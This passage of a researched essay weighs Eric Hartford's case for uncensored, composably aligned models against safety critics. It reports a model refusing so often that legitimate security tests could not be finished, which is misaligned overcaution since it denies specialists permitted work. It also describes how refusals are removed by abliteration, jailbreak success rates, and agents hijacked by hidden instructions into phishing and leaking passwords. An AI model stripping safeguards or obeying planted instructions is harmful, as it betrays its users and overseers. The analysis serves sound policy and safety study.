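Hartford has described the person in charge as the owner of the computer (in the essay), the service provider (in the 404 Media interview) and "the system owner" (on the Dolphin 3.0 card). Somebody who runs Dolphin at home fits all three descriptions, but the charity's clients fit none of them. In his DeepSeek essay Hartford wrote that AI should serve "users, not corporations or governments", yet he also wanted organisations including Disney and Chick-fil-A to choose their own alignment. He could say that users who dislike one provider's rules can try another, which is a good answer if another provider is available.

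Deployers have a lot of control over people who use the model through their website. Those users can't edit the system prompt, detach the adapter or switch off the guard model, so they can only try to get around the rules through how they word their messages. Somebody who has downloaded the model can leave the system prompt blank and never install the other layers. Composable alignment is therefore a reasonable way to set what a public chatbot refuses, but it doesn't limit what someone might do with the same model at home.

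Built-in refusals don't stop a determined person either. Siao Si calls the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1 "illusory and easily removed" and says the same of other open-weight models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that among Meta's Llama 3 models with their safeguards removed, the larger ones had more dangerous capabilities. Hartford could fairly say that the protection he leaves out was never very strong. But removing it takes some skill, or at least a search for a copy that somebody else has altered, and neither is needed when a model is released without refusals and whoever runs it adds none.

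Leaving out alignment also matters when a deployer is merely careless. The Phi-2 card advises deployers to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service, and warns that the model will otherwise comply even with unethical requests, but nothing makes deployers follow this advice. Hartford could have supplied a basic safety adapter with the model and explained how to detach it. Deployers would have kept every choice he wanted them to have, and users would have had some protection if their deployer never read the card.

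Hartford did build limits into one of his own models. He designed Samantha, his May 2023 companion chatbot, to be friendly and patient, to believe it was sentient, and to decline illegal requests, romance, roleplay and sex. "There are a million sexbots, the world doesn't need one more," he wrote in *Meet Samantha*. He spent six days and $1,000 using GPT-4 to generate about 6,000 conversations that fit this character.

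Two days after Samantha's release, Hartford reported that the model often avoided committing to an opinion, although he had wanted it to express its opinions freely. He had also noticed that the imaginary user in the conversations GPT-4 wrote behaved as if he already knew Samantha's rules. The training data therefore probably contained few examples of a user testing those rules.

Samantha shows that a model's maker can choose its values, but not that alignment can be added as a separate layer. Hartford trained the LLaMA base model directly on the conversations, so Samantha learned to chat and to refuse from the same data, much like the models he had criticised. To demonstrate composable alignment, he could have trained Samantha's character into an adapter on top of WizardLM-Uncensored, then swapped that adapter for one with a different character.

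Samantha offers a small piece of evidence that built-in limits are harder to remove than limits in a system prompt. Hartford had asked people not to request an uncensored version, but MrDevolver requested one anyway in *Samantha wants to be your friend and companion?*, a discussion on Hugging Face. A reply, apparently from Hartford, said "I won't do it" and added that his blog taught people how to do it themselves. Someone in the discussion found the instructions complicated, said they had no experience, and hoped someone more skilled would do it. If Samantha's limits had been in a system prompt, anyone with a downloaded copy could have deleted them in a few seconds.

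## The spread of uncensored models and the safety critics' response

In 2023, people who wanted a chatbot that wouldn't refuse requests mostly had to wait for someone with Hartford's skills to train one. By 2026 they had thousands to choose from, most of which drew little on his method.

### From filtered data to abliteration

Hartford's influence is clearest in the first few months. In June 2023 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert already called the Wizard models popular. He added in Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* that the uncensored versions beat the originals on automatic tests of helpfulness, which gave developers a reason to use them whatever they thought of the politics. Dolphin later spread Hartford's reasoning along with his models, through the link on the Dolphin 3.0 card and passages copied from his essay into the project's whitepaper.

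Others developed abliteration, which suppresses refusals by altering a finished model's parameters, without filtering data or retraining. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, cites the June 2024 paper behind the method, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They found that a model's refusals depend largely on one pattern in its internal activity, and that suppressing this pattern largely stops the refusals. Free software now automates abliteration.

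In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. They outnumbered the models whose guardrails people had removed in other ways. The count doesn't measure how many people use them, and it can include many versions of the same model.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the automated tools, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Hartford had made much the same complaint three years earlier. But abliteration weakens his premise that composable alignment has to start from an unaligned model, because anyone can now make a rough one from an aligned release.

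By autumn 2026, companies and celebrities were offering uncensored models too. At the end of August, the Palo Alto start-up Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the start-up advertises AI that "doesn't say no", but that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. This is close to what Hartford proposed, since a deployer starts with a model that refuses very little and chooses its own limits, but it also shows how few limits a deployer might choose. The start-up says the model's other abilities are unchanged, though Hadley notes that the technique of abliteration can measurably degrade a model.

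In October the YouTuber PewDiePie presented Ajax, an "uncensored" model for home computers. Downing (2026) reports in *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* that PewDiePie said OpenAI had banned him twice over distillation (training one model on another's answers). Hartford trained his early models in a similar way, on answers from OpenAI's models.

### What the critics object to

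Of the prominent critics, Lambert comes closest to answering Hartford directly. He cited Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored as a model released with a warning that it could produce harmful outputs. He argued that a warning wasn't enough, because people would deploy such models anyway once they were good enough. Developers were competing to make open models more helpful, while very few were working on making them harmless.

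Lambert accepted part of the reasoning behind composable alignment. He wrote that uncensored models followed the same logic as Anthropic, which had trained a helpful model first and then used it to build a harmless one. But he doubted that they matched "the spirit of the work", and open-source developers had so far completed only the first step. He suggested adding bias and alignment tests to the public rankings of open models, and thought Hugging Face might offer safety training to developers before they uploaded their work.

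Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, commented on uncensored chatbots in general for the New York Times's July 2023 article. He thought the concern was legitimate because such chatbots will say anything, but he asked what remedy would suit a society that prizes free speech. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, went further in his January 2024 IEEE Spectrum article, *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous*. He called downloadable models "unsecured" and urged developers to pause new releases until they can stop bad actors from easily removing the safety features. Hartford's models cannot meet that condition because he deliberately leaves those features out.

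The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also addresses the practice rather than Hartford himself. Its November 2025 update estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and NPR gives the same estimate from the report's most recent edition. The update also found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A closed model's safeguards can therefore fail, but its owner can watch for attacks and fix the weaknesses, which nobody can do for a model that strangers have already downloaded.

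### Evidence of misuse

There is little public evidence that people have done serious harm with uncensored models. NPR collected a few cases. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted help getting an AI model to make scam calls, and another recommended Weidmann's tool. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. The first two cases are boasts or stated intentions, with no sign that either led to a crime, and the third is similar to the erotic roleplay that Hartford defends.

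Researchers would struggle to find more cases of misuse even if it were common, because a model on a private computer works without an internet connection and its developer never sees the conversations. A lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. According to Hadley, it contains more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths. The list covers AI tools of every kind, and he doesn't say how many cases involved uncensored models. People have also planned violence with ordinary commercial chatbots, so the total doesn't measure the effect of removing refusals.

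Hadley's organisation also ran a systematic test, published in July 2026. It sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright in 57% of answers, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Two models that third parties had modified to remove refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

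Removing refusals clearly made models less safe, but models that kept their refusals were also far from safe. The testers asked each question only once and used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), so these models would probably have done even worse against a persistent user. The safest models included both Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

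### Marginal risk and more capable models

A model that complies with a dangerous request may add nothing to what the person could have found in a library. Critics and defenders of open models therefore argue about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. 40 of them would succeed with a search engine, and 42 would succeed with a new model. The marginal risk of releasing the model is two additional attacks, even if all 42 attackers used it.

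Hadley's team tried to measure something similar. For each request, they used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what the searches found. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

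These results count against the claim that a chatbot only repeats what is already online. But they are less alarming than they seem, because one bad answer was enough to put a model among the 15, and detailed instructions don't give anyone the materials or skill to follow them. Hadley's organisation also designed and graded its own test. Hadley thinks the focus on instructions misses part of the danger anyway, because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can encourage an isolated person over a long conversation.

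When Hartford wrote his essay, his uncensored models had between 7 and 30 billion parameters, and an attacker could get little from them except text. The open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated that model, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI set it the practical task of developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

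The gap in hacking ability then narrowed quickly. In July, British and American government testers found that another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, couldn't achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests from this that the alarm may exceed the threat. But GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released after a delay over cybersecurity risk, built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, built 56.

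In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they grant that it can also help defenders. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones, but the government's results for GLM-5.2 point the same way.

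Hartford's argument doesn't apply well to models that can write software exploits. He defended people's freedom to learn things, and his best reply about bomb recipes is that the information is already public. A working exploit for a newly discovered flaw isn't public, so the model has to produce it, doing work that would otherwise take a skilled person. His arguments about fiction and political values are as good as they were in 2023, but writing a novel doesn't require a model that can break into computers.

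Strict refusals hurt legitimate specialists most. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested models on offensive hacking and sensitive biology, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Both a security researcher testing a client's network and a criminal hacker would have good reason to choose GLM-5.2.

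As far as is publicly known, the worst predictions about GLM-5.3 have not come true. On 6 October, more than a month after its release, Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His observation carries some weight, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

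Marginal risk also depends on whose release is in question. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, capable attackers could remove its refusals themselves. An altered copy mainly adds convenience, which matters most to people who lack the skill to alter a model or the expensive hardware to run a large one. The start-up Abliteration provides both. Most of the marginal risk of a very capable model probably comes from the original release, so Hartford could fairly ask why critics blame the person who removes the refusals more than the company that published the weights.

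### What the critics would do instead

Hartford and his critics largely agree that anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. In Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, Lambert writes that building safety into accessible parameters protects "only liability rather than malicious use". Developers do most safety training after pretraining, with thousands of times less computing power, so he expects others will usually be able to undo it. Hartford concludes that developers should leave refusals out and let deployers add what they need. Many critics conclude instead that developers need a better safeguard before they publish, or should hold back the most dangerous models.

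According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report* recommends that developers test what harm a model could do before releasing it. Hadley wants them to also try removing their own model's refusals and publish the results. If they succeed and the model is very capable, he thinks they may need to limit or cancel the release. He doesn't oppose open weights, which he calls among the most valuable developments in the field. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate why he wants the extra test. The centre tested the model with its refusals in place and calls its findings a lower bound because users can remove those refusals.

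According to NPR, the same report says that platforms such as Hugging Face can also limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. That would cover a model built for fraud, but probably not Dolphin, which Hartford offers for general use. Removing every uncensored model would also take away tools that security researchers and police trainers use. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his tool available if that happens. He argues that restrictions would leave unrestricted models in the hands of the powerful and "lock in power structures forever".

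Filtering the pretraining data is the alternative that bears most directly on Hartford's argument. Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model and only exposes what the base model already learned, so defenders can say that an uncensored release creates nothing new. But that defense covers only what the base model learned, and developers can limit this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

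O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data from which a multi-stage filter had removed documents about biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. The team then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

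The result suggests a compromise that neither side has had much reason to propose. A developer could publish a filtered base model with no refusals, and Hartford could turn it into an assistant that never lectures anyone. Because of the filtering, the assistant would still be a poor guide to making a biological weapon. The filtering would hardly affect novelists, but it would make the model less useful to some biologists.

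But filtering has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Their models were only about the size of the smallest WizardLM-Uncensored, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Hacking would be harder to filter because the skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Hadley similarly argues that a system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives.

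### Hartford's attack on the DeepSeek evaluation

In an essay posted on 4 October 2025, Hartford criticised the government's safety testers at CAISI for their evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had announced the evaluation four days earlier. Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" and said its real purpose was to protect American companies from free competition.

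The announcement supports some of Hartford's criticism. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Commerce Secretary declares that "American AI dominates" and calls reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Some of the 19 benchmarks were private, as Hartford complained, so outsiders can't repeat those tests. He is also right that the agency presented no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors, but it didn't allege any in the announcement. The agency based its warning on weak security and on censorship of the models' answers.

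When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hartford doesn't dispute the difference. He says DeepSeek had spent less on safety training, and that CAISI would have found the same weakness in other open models if it had tested any.

CAISI did test one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other three American models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4. Hartford is right that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon. NIST's announcement doesn't list the American models behind the 8% figure, so the figure can't show how gpt-oss did. In the same essay, Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Later evidence suggests that open-weight models don't have to be this easy to jailbreak. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted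 public jailbreaks moderately well.

Hartford also makes smaller mistakes about DeepSeek. He says the company released everything under the Apache 2.0 licence, but its pages for the three tested models list the MIT licence. This hardly affects his argument, since both licences let people use, alter and sell the models. His claim that anyone can "recreate it all from scratch" matters more. DeepSeek published weights and research papers, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it also obtains proprietary datasets under contract, and nobody outside the company can repeat the training exactly without them.

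He also dismisses the finding on price, saying that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token (no methodology provided)". CAISI had compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance, not the price per token. As Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, GPT-5-mini was about 35% cheaper once the testers counted retries and the use of other software.

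Hartford's central distinction is between sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China and running its models at home. He says the agency deliberately blurred the two. But Ticong reports that CAISI tested downloaded weights on its own machines, so the weaknesses it found are in the models themselves, including copies that people run privately.

Hartford's list of the evaluation's findings omits one of those weaknesses. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away their users' passwords.

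Agent hijacking should worry Hartford more than jailbreaks do, because it makes an agent follow a stranger's instructions against the interests of its user, whom a jailbroken model still obeys. Running the model at home doesn't prevent hijacking if the agent can read incoming email and send replies. The guard model he recommends might catch some attacks, but an owner who wants a computer to follow his instructions also needs a model that can refuse other people's.
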